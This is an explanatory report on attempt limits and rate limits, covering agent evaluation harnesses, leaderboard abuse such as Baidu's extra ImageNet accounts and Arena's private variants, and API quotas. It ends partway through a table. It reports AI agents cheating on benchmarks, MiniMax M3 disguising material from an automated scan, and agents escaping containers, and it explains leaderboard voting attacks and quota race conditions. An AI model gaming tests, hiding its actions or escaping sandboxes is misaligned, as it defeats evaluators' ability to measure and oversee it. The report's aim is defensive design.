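If a submission crashes the scorer, the service could keep rerunning it forever. After a set number of tries, the service should record a failure and leave the attempt counted. Restoring the attempt after every crash would be risky, because a submission could inspect the hidden tests and then crash the scorer to get the attempt back. Thieves could similarly get extra PIN guesses on early smart cards by cutting the power before the card recorded a wrong guess.

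*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists related rules for harnesses in general. A harness should log an action that has outside effects before performing it, count each billed request once, and limit retries. The paper tests these rules on Joshi's own harness, so they are one developer's engineering advice rather than evidence about harnesses in general.

Suppose the connection drops after the service scores a submission but before the agent receives the result. If the agent resubmits the same work with the same request number, the service returns the saved result without counting another attempt. If the work has changed, the service rejects it under the old number, and the agent has to use a new attempt.

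The service compares the work as well as the number because identifiers can repeat by accident. Joshi notes that when a harness asks a model to redo an interrupted reply, the new reply may reuse identifiers from the old one, leaving one identifier with two results.

Next, the agent damages its own project, and the harness restores a checkpoint from just after attempt 12. The agent's files and notes now show 12 attempts used, but the service still records 18, so two remain. If the checkpoint had included the count, restoring it would have rolled the count back and given the agent six extra attempts, even if the harness restored it only to repair the project.

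The run may have benefited from those six attempts even though the agent no longer has their results, which is a reason to keep counting them. A copy of the results may survive in another folder, or the operator may have picked that checkpoint because the later scores were worse.

In Evo-Bench, an agent running on Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 of its evaluations and then restored the files from its 13th version, which had scored best. The evaluation count stayed at 20 after the files were restored.

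Finally, the agent uses attempt 19 and starts a sub-agent, a second agent that works on part of the task. Both submit work at the same moment. The service checks and raises the count in a single step, so it gives one of them attempt 20 and refuses the other.

An attempt limit works only if the service counts requests from an agent and its sub-agents against the same run. If each sub-agent had its own limit, an agent could get more attempts by starting more sub-agents, just as Signal's operator could have gained guesses by isolating copies of an enclave. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) also treats sub-agents that start and finish within a session as part of the same run, and it places budgets that cover several runs in a separate layer above the harness. Evo-Bench avoids simultaneous requests by letting only the main agent request an evaluation and allowing only one evaluation at a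 time.

### What counts as one attempt

The example above assumes that everyone agrees on what an attempt is, but two benchmarks with the same limit may charge for different things.

Evo-Bench gives the agent 20 evaluations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. Every formal evaluation counts toward the 20, whatever the outcome. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B used one on a version that crashed on 159 of the 160 tasks. Another, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, used its last two on code it hadn't changed.

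It makes sense to count repeat evaluations of unchanged code against an agent's limit, because the same code doesn't always get the same score. In the Qwen run, three evaluations of identical versions differed by up to 2.2 points. If repeats didn't count, an agent could keep evaluating one version until it got a lucky score. This would help it less in Evo-Bench, where the final score comes from separate tasks, than in a test that reports the agent's best attempt.

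*Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for an agent that chooses and arranges related protein sequences as input for AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein shapes. For each group of proteins, the agent may make at most 60 completed submissions, including a compulsory first run with AlphaFold's default input, and at most 600 calls to its language model.

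A failed or invalid submission doesn't count towards the 60. Every model call counts towards the 600, including calls the agent makes to correct a rejected submission. After using all 600, the agent gets up to two more calls to finish its report and choose a result, but it can't submit anything new.

Both rules make sense given what the agent learns from a failure. In the protein study, a submission that fails the format check returns an error message but no prediction, so the agent learns how to fix its input but not which input works best. The limit on model calls stops it from trying forever. In Evo-Bench, evaluating even the version that crashed on 159 tasks produced a score and a record of what went wrong on the real validation tasks. If such evaluations didn't count as attempts, an agent could use deliberately broken versions to gather information.

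Zhang and colleagues also withhold the most valuable feedback from the agent. The agent sees AlphaFold's confidence in each prediction. The harness also compares the prediction with the known structure, but the agent never sees that result in the main experiment. Extra submissions would therefore let it search for inputs that make AlphaFold more confident, but would not let it search directly for the right answer.

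A benchmark should state whether crashes, invalid submissions, repeated work and requests from sub-agents count toward its submission limit, and what feedback the agent receives in each case. Without these details, a limit of 60 submissions is hard to interpret.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when the harness counts correctly, an evaluator has to decide how to score attempts in which the agent cheated. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

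METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
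| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so this task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

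Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts raises the estimate if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because this removes likely failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

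METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged that the model was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other test results OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

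### Preventing cheating or catching it afterwards

Some preventive measures are simple and work well. When Thaman hardened the test environment, for example by removing the scorer's data files from the agent's reach, the share of runs with exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

Zheng and colleagues estimated what a separate scoring environment would have prevented in the runs they studied. They considered four kinds of weakness:

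- The agent can see hidden material.
- It can change something that belongs to the scorer.
- It can pass the scorer something other than the agreed submission.
- It can control the place from which the harness reads the score.

For each kind, separate scoring would have blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. These figures come from tracing recorded exploits rather than repeating the runs, so an agent might have found another exploit. Separate scoring wouldn't have helped with scorers that treat errors as passes or tests that accept a bad solution.

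Measures that prevent cheating can also block honest work. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline so that agents can't look up the answers. For hacking tests, it allows software installation and access to a list of approved websites, because testers may underestimate what an agent can do if they block the tools people normally use.

Detection can find methods of cheating that nobody anticipated, but it takes effort and can fail. The full review in Zheng and colleagues' system costs $5 to $10 per case, but its basic check of the event records needs no language model and takes less than two minutes. Agents may hide what they did. In Evo-Bench, MiniMax M3 tried to disguise material from an automated scan for benchmark answers. A later review of the complete records caught the attempt, and Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero. METR says it could become more worried if future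 models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Preventing extra attempts is clearly better than detecting them afterwards. Checking whether a run has used its 20 attempts requires no judgement about the agent's methods. If an evaluator discovers after the run that the agent took 50, the agent has already used the extra feedback, and the evaluator can only fail or discard the run. Evaluators still need to review transcripts to see how the agent used the attempts it was allowed. Preventive measures don't hide that evidence. For example, the failed edits to SWE-bench's tests remained visible in CAISI's logs.

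Running the counter on a separate machine should take little computing, since the count changes only a few dozen times per run. Scoring takes more, but the test needs that computing wherever scoring runs. The added work is copying submissions, starting clean environments and maintaining the second machine. The 25–31% increase in RewardHackingAgents comes from extra checks rather than separate hosts, so it doesn't indicate the overhead of a second machine.

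The same test can also give different results in two environments. Hua describes a self-test whose result changed when the sandbox changed. An evaluator who scores work on a second machine could mistake such a difference for a fault in the agent's work.

A cheaper option is to put the scoring service in its own container, an isolated environment on the same computer. This can largely close the four kinds of weakness that Zheng and colleagues considered, but it fails if the agent escapes its sandbox. In two of their 178 task packages, agents got out through the software that controls the container. Hua's system signs test results outside the agent's sandbox, but the software that checks the work and the software that publishes it share a virtual machine and a user account, which Hua acknowledges limits the protection. For an ordinary programming test, a separate container is probably enough.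 A test of hacking ability justifies a separate machine, because the agent may be good at breaking out of containers.

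## Leaderboard submission limits, from ImageNet in 2015 to model rankings today

The organiser of a benchmark leaderboard usually keeps the hidden answers, the scorer and the submission count on its own server, so entrants, who submit from outside, can't reset the count or edit the scorer the way some AI agents have done during tests. But an entrant may get more attempts by opening more accounts, and some leaderboards allow so many attempts that an entrant can get a better score just by picking its best result.

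The limited party is the team or company that enters a model. It controls its models and every account it opens. The limit applies to scores on the hidden test and is normally counted per account.

### Baidu's thirty accounts

In the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, entrants built programs that recognise objects in photographs. They sent their programs' answers for a set of test images to a server, which compared them with hidden labels and returned a score. The rules allowed two submissions a week.

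ImageNet (2015) reported on 2 June that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. A single account could have made about 48 in those 24 weeks. The limit failed because it applied to each account and the team could create more accounts, which is the Sybil attack described at the start of this report.

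The organisers noticed the irregular submissions on 14 May, and five days later they published ImageNet's first notice, which did not name the team. They then told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. They were also concerned about any new Baidu entry that built on these results, because the team could not unlearn what it had learned from the scores.

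The team apologised for what it called a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu's inquiry found a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and that Baidu dismissed the scientist who had signed the apology. In *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, dswalter quotes another defence, that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could make about 260 submissions between them. Even on that reading, five people could make only 10 submissions a week, and the organisers recorded more than 40 in five days in March.

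Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar models and use the test scores to decide what to work on next. They did not estimate how much Baidu had gained, but its lead over Google was 0.22 percentage points, so a small gain could have changed the order.

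### What a score gives away

Suppose a test has n items, each labelled 0 or 1, and an entrant who knows none of the labels submits a list of random guesses. On average he gets half right, but luck typically moves his score up or down by about 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 items. If the server reports 50.6%, he has learned that this list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than not.

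Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to exploit this:

1. Submit k random lists.
2. Keep the lists that score above half.
3. For each item, choose the label that most of the kept lists gave it.
4. Submit the result.

Each kept list is right on any given item with a probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The advantage is tiny, but all the kept lists lean towards the truth, while their errors mostly cancel out. If m lists each have a small advantage δ, a majority vote has an advantage of about 0.8 × δ × √m. Here δ is 0.4/√n and m is about k/2, so the false gain is roughly

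0.8 × (0.4/√n) × √(k/2) ≈ 0.23 × √(k/n).

This approximation holds when k is well below n. On a test with 4,000 items, 48 submissions would raise the score from 50% to about 52.5%, and 200 would raise it to about 55%. The entrant therefore needs four times as many submissions to double his false gain. He would gain more by also including in the vote the lists that scored below 50%, with every label reversed.

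Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to calculate the leaderboard score. The final list scored well above half on those 4,000. It scored about half on the other 8,000, because the entrant had received no information about them.

Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of items, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, was rounding to a thousandth of a percentage point.

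ImageNet has a thousand categories rather than two, which makes blind guessing much less effective. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) analyses this effect for an entrant with no prior knowledge of the answers. It also tests ways to use a good model to reduce the uncertainty about each label. If a model has narrowed a photograph down to two breeds of dog, the problem becomes much more like the two-class case.

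### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects the score without limiting the number of submissions. The server stores the lowest error rate it has reported to each entrant. If a new submission's error rate is lower than the stored rate by more than a fixed step, η, the server reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it reports the stored rate again.

This makes the voting attack much weaker. After the first few random lists, hardly any beat the previous best by a full step, so the entrant keeps getting the same answer and can't tell which lists scored slightly above half.

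Blum and Hardt bound the error by counting the possible histories of a competition. The reported rate starts no higher than 1 and falls by about η each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. A list of when each change happened and what the new rate was records the entire history in about (1/η) × log(kn) bits. The fewer bits an entrant has received, the less he can have fitted his work to the test. If ε is the error from this fitting, the proof requires ε²n to be about as large as the number of bits.

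The step itself adds an error of up to η. A small step gives precise scores but reveals more, and a large step does the reverse. Setting ε equal to η balances the two and gives a total error of at most the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee covers only the best result so far, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log(k)/n), even if the entrant chooses all k submissions in advance.

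The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small numbers of submissions. If its unstated constant is 1, it allows an error of 0.15 on a 4,000-item test after 200 submissions, while the voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard gains only about 0.05. But after 20,000 submissions the allowed error rises only to 0.17, while an ordinary leaderboard would be useless against a determined attacker. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was much smaller than the guarantee allows and stayed within the range that chance would produce.

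An organiser may not know what step to use, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. It reports an improvement only if it is large compared with the random variation between the two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. Honest entrants lose some useful feedback because they can't see small improvements or find out how much worse a failed idea was.

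Extra accounts still help an entrant against the Ladder if the server runs a separate copy of it for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds to keep the same guarantee, so thirty accounts would need about thirty times as many test items. With the original test set, the error bound would be about three times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one copy for each place on the leaderboard, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

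### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a similar problem for researchers who check many ideas against the same held-back data, or *holdout*. In the paper's setup, the researcher can study a separate training set freely but can query the holdout only through a program.

The Thresholdout algorithm takes a measurement from the researcher, such as a model's accuracy, and compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm returns only a single bit of information, confirming that they agree. If they differ by too much, the researcher has *overfitted*, meaning that the result reflects accidents of the training data, and the algorithm returns a number with random noise added.

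The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. It therefore still needs a counter, but the counter increases only when an answer reveals that the researcher has overfitted.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simple argument for why short answers are safer. Suppose a researcher who planned his analysis in advance would be misled with probability β. If he instead chooses it after seeing answers that fit in b bits, there are at most 2^b sets of answers he could have seen, so his chance of being misled is at most

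2^b × β.

Ten yes-or-no answers multiply the risk by at most 1,024. Ten exact scores on a 4,000-item test could multiply it by about 10^36, because each score has 4,001 possible values. These are worst cases, but they show that the protection from a ten-attempt limit depends heavily on what each attempt returns.

Thresholdout suits an organisation that guards its own test data better than it suits a typical Kaggle competition. The method requires that the researcher not see the holdout at all, while Kaggle gives entrants the test items and hides only the labels.

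### How much ordinary reuse inflates scores

In practice, people who reuse a test set honestly seem to overfit to it very little. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part without telling entrants which items are in which. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the private scores to choose the winner at the end. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

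The public and private scores were nearly always close. One speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test items. On a two-class test of that size, a single attacker who knew nothing could have used the voting method to reach a public score above 90% with that many submissions. Yet among the top tenth of real submissions, private scores were only about one percentage point higher than public scores.

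The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a faulty split. One competition had a public test set of 90 items, and another used brain recordings from seven people. Based on their results, Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limits on test reuse make machine learning more reliable.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea by building new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images.

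The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. If years of tuning against the old images had caused the drop, the newer model should have lost more. Instead it lost less, and its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because selecting the easiest ones almost restored the original accuracy.

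These results surprised many specialists. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for wider use of competitions, describes its authors as deeply surprised. Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. If researchers use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

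Kaggle limited submissions, so its results can't show that such limits are unnecessary. Its entrants also had little reason to inflate their public scores, since the private scores decided the prizes. The ImageNet result is better evidence on whether limits are needed, because it concerns the benchmark's validation images, which researchers can use as often as they like without going through the test server.

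Neither study offers much evidence about deliberate abuse. Both measured people who were mostly trying to build better models, and Roelofs and colleagues limit their conclusion to overfitting that occurs "naturally". A program that searches automatically for the highest score may behave differently. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a learning program and found *overtuning*, a related problem, in about 40% of them. The studies suggest that Baidu may have gained little from its extra submissions, but they don't rule out a gain of 0.22 points.

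Kaggle's private score is a strong defence because entrants receive no feedback on it until the competition ends. A permanent leaderboard has no such end, so its organiser must either keep reusing the test or keep finding new test items.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, constantly collects new test items. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating.

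Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test many unreleased variants of a model on Arena under false names and choose which one to publish. They found 27 variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought the company's total to 43. Arena set no fixed limit on the number of variants, so Meta did not need extra accounts.

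To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

They also simulated choosing the best of many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty.

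Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It added that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error.

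Arena is right about the margin of error, but that doesn't answer the objection. Each copy's score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a company benefits from publishing only the higher of two scores, even though neither is wrong. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error, which may be why Arena's figure is lower.

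*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked from Arena's reply, states that this kind of luck grows with √(log(M)/n) for M variants and n votes. It grows much more slowly than the √(k/n) of the voting attack because the company only picks a winner and does not combine the results. Luck therefore probably adds tens of points at most, and the claim of 100 points looks much too high if it refers to luck alone.

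In the note, Arena also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that if one variant really is better, helping the company find it is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable when visitors' votes reflect what the model's users will want. But a company can tune a variant to please Arena's voters and then release a different one. Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

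Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard.

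Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Arena was defending its own product, and many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still sets no numerical limit on the variants a company can test before release. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version dated 30 April 2026), allows multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena gives each variant an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws it, and shares the result privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score, so the company can't withdraw it.

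If a company releases a model that it has tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify the number of votes.

The new votes play the same role as Kaggle's private test set, since the company could not have used them to choose the model. They work better if Arena discards the earlier votes, but the policy doesn't specify whether it does. If Arena combines the old and new votes, a lucky gain of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points after another 3,000.

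Arena also tries to stop companies from entering one model and releasing another. Under the later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company whose model appears on the leaderboard shortly before release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on the leaderboard. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

New votes remove luck, but they don't show how many variants a company tried. Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that companies can still hide their weaker results, and that seeing those results would help the public judge how good the companies are at building models.

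Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time. The cap should be easier to enforce than ImageNet's, because Arena deals with companies that eventually release their models under their own names. But it would limit only the rate of testing, since a company with enough time could still try 27 variants in nine batches of three. Publishing all the scores therefore matters more.

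## Model API quotas and customers with many accounts

Customers of language-model companies open extra accounts to get past limits, as Baidu's team did on ImageNet, but on a much larger scale. The companies run their models on servers they control, and customers' programs send requests through an *API*, an interface for other software. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge.

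The customer is the limited party, and the gated resource is the model's answers and the computing time they take. The provider controls the model, the counter and the clock, so a customer can't edit the count, restore an old one or skip a delay. A customer can still exploit the timing of requests if the provider counts carelessly, or spread requests over many limit keys, such as separate accounts.

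### The token bucket

A standard design for such a limit is the *token bucket*. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second, and each request uses some of them up. (Language models also read and write text in pieces called tokens. A provider may charge one bucket token for each piece of text, or one for each request.) When a request arrives, the server does the following:

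1. It works out how much time has passed since it last updated the bucket and adds the tokens due, up to the maximum:

   tokens = min(B, tokens + r × elapsed time).

2. If the bucket now holds enough tokens for the request, the server subtracts them and runs the model.
3. If not, it refuses the request.

Suppose B is 60, r is one a second, and each request uses one token. A customer who has been idle for a while can send 60 requests at once and then one a second. The bucket never holds more than 60 tokens, however long he stays idle, so he can't save up a month's allowance and use it in a minute.

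In a period of length T, an account starts with at most B tokens and receives at most rT more. It can't spend tokens it never had, so it gets at most B + rT. In an hour that is 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 requests. Someone with m accounts has m buckets and gets at most

m(B + rT).

A hundred accounts would allow 366,000 requests in the same hour.

A simpler counter allows 60 requests per clock minute and resets when the next minute starts, but it is easier to exploit by timing. A customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. That makes 120 requests within two seconds, whereas the bucket would have allowed 62.

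Providers usually apply several limits together, because 60 short questions take far less computing than 60 long documents. The software company GitLab buys access to models from several providers. Its internal guide, *AI Gateway rate limits*, lists limits on requests per minute, input and output text per minute, and simultaneous requests.

### Parallel requests and separate counters

Suppose an account has five requests left and its owner sends 50 at the same instant. The provider handles them in 50 separate processes. Each process reads the 5, checks that it is above zero, and starts the model. Each then writes back 4. The customer has received 50 answers but been charged for one request. If he does this five times, he gets 250 answers from an allowance of five.

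If each process used a database operation to subtract one, instead of writing back its own result, the balance would end at −45. That would stop the second round but not the first, and a negative balance doesn't deter a customer who can open a new account for free.

The remedy, as for simultaneous PIN guesses, is to check and change the count in a single step, called an *atomic* operation. Each process sends the database a request to subtract one only if at least one is left, and to report whether it did. The database handles the 50 requests one at a time, so five succeed and 45 fail. With a token bucket, the refill has to be part of the same operation. Otherwise two processes could each add the ten tokens due for the same ten seconds.

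The second error comes from running several servers. If a provider spreads requests over eight servers and each keeps its own bucket for every account, a customer whose requests reach all eight gets

8 × 3,660 = 29,280

requests in an hour instead of 3,660. This is the same multiplication that Signal's designers feared from isolated copies of an enclave, except that here the provider creates the copies by mistake and the customer doesn't need to tamper with anything.

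The provider can avoid this by keeping all the buckets in one shared database, but then every request has to wait for that database. It could instead give each server an eighth of the bucket and an eighth of the refill rate. The total would be right, but a customer whose requests all went to one server would get only an eighth of what he paid for. A good compromise is to have each server take tokens from the shared database in small batches, say ten at a time, and use them locally. The total can't exceed the limit, because the database subtracts each batch before any server uses it. If a server crashes, the customer loses at most ten tokens.

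If the shared database fails, a provider might reasonably let requests through for a few minutes, even though the principle of fail-safe defaults implies refusing everyone. The provider loses some computing time on uncounted answers, whereas uncounted guesses at a phone's passcode could expose all the owner's data.

### Charging for an answer of unknown length

When a request arrives, the provider knows how long the prompt is but not how long the response will be. If it checks the balance first and charges for the response afterwards, the customer can exceed the balance even if the subtraction is atomic.

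For example, suppose a customer has 10,000 output tokens left in its quota and sends 20 requests at once, each of which may produce up to 4,000. The provider starts them all because the balance is still positive when each one arrives. By the time it deducts their output from the quota, the customer may have received 80,000 tokens.

The provider can prevent this by reserving each request's maximum token count before the model starts and refunding the unused tokens afterward. The first two requests reserve 4,000 tokens each, which leaves 2,000, so the provider refuses the third. If the first answer takes only 1,000 tokens, the provider refunds 3,000. The balance rises to 5,000, and another request can start.

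Models usually send their answers a few words at a time, so if the provider refunded every unfinished request in full, a customer could disconnect just before the end of each answer and get nearly all of it for free. The provider should charge for whatever the model had produced when the customer disconnected. Each reservation also needs its own number, so that a repeated message can't trigger a second refund.

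Reserving the maximum can delay honest customers. Someone who allows 4,000 tokens for answers that normally take 200 reserves twenty times what he needs, so the provider may refuse his next request even though he has used little. He can avoid this by setting a lower maximum.

### How trial accounts helped exhaust GitLab's quota

GitLab also sells an AI service that passes users' requests to Anthropic's Claude models. GitLab buys this access under its own account, so Anthropic applied a single quota to all of GitLab's users combined.

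On 31 March 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 began to get frequent errors. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) traces the problem to a single network address. Someone using that address had automated trial accounts and sent more than 68% of the requests to one entry point of the service, which exhausted the shared quota. Users could continue working by switching to another model.

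The 68% refers to that entry point alone, so it doesn't show how much of the whole quota the trial accounts used. Anthropic's limit had worked as intended, but GitLab had not stopped a few users from taking everyone else's share. GitLab had not configured limits for the two models, and its monitoring didn't add up usage across the two services that drew on the quota, so each service's usage could look normal while the total was over the limit.

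GitLab blocked the address, and suspicious traffic fell sharply, although some continued from other addresses. IsDown's *Rate Limit Errors on Claude models* (2026), a copy of GitLab's public updates, lists the disruption as lasting about 12 hours, though errors were near zero about five and a half hours after the first update. GitLab then worked on combined monitoring, the missing limits and a permanent fix for trial abuse, and asked Anthropic for a larger quota.

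Another way to protect paying customers is to limit all trial accounts together to a fixed share of the quota, such as a tenth. Someone who opened a thousand more trial accounts would then compete only for that tenth. The limit works without identifying which accounts belong to the same person. But an abuser could still use up the whole share and leave nothing for honest people on trial accounts.

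### Free trials and device identifiers

A provider can use the customer's device as the limit key for a free trial. Suppose an app offers 20 free requests per device. When someone installs it, the app generates a random identifier, saves it on the phone and sends it with every request. The provider counts the requests on its own server, where the user can't alter the count.

But the user can delete the app's saved data. The app then generates a new identifier, and the server starts a new count at zero. The user benefits as much as from a rollback, although the old count stays at 20 under an identifier that nobody will use again. A website that recognises visitors by a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser, has the same weakness.

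An identifier built into the hardware is harder to change, but the provider normally gets it from software on the user's machine. A user who controls that software can make it report a different identifier. A virtual machine can also present new hardware identifiers each time it starts.

The phone's manufacturer could record that a phone has already had its trial and confirm this to the provider in a signed message. If the record survived a full erase, resetting the phone would not get the user another trial. However, the provider would also deny a trial to honest new customers who bought such a phone second-hand.

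### The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

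The alleged purpose was *distillation*, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected that these companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from proxy services that resell it through networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

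Anthropic linked the accounts using several kinds of evidence. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Request metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in Moonshot's case it matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same activity on their own systems.

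None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment, Babu reported for Reuters in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. China's commerce ministry later rejected similar accusations from the US government. It said there was no evidence for claims about a Moonshot model released in July, in a reply translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. In September, the ministry again called the US claims groundless and described distillation as common practice, including among US companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Neither statement mentions fraudulent accounts.

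The counts come only from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for US controls on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools*, reported that many people responded sceptically, pointing to Anthropic's own disputes over training data. Those disputes bear on whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but they don't make its figures wrong. The account totals are probably more reliable than the attributions, because Anthropic can see its own accounts but has to infer who is behind them.

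### Why a limit on each account missed them

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account. Later disclosures show the same pattern. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports a June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several more. The table gives Anthropic's figures and attributions, along with averages calculated from those figures.

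| Alleged user | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account |
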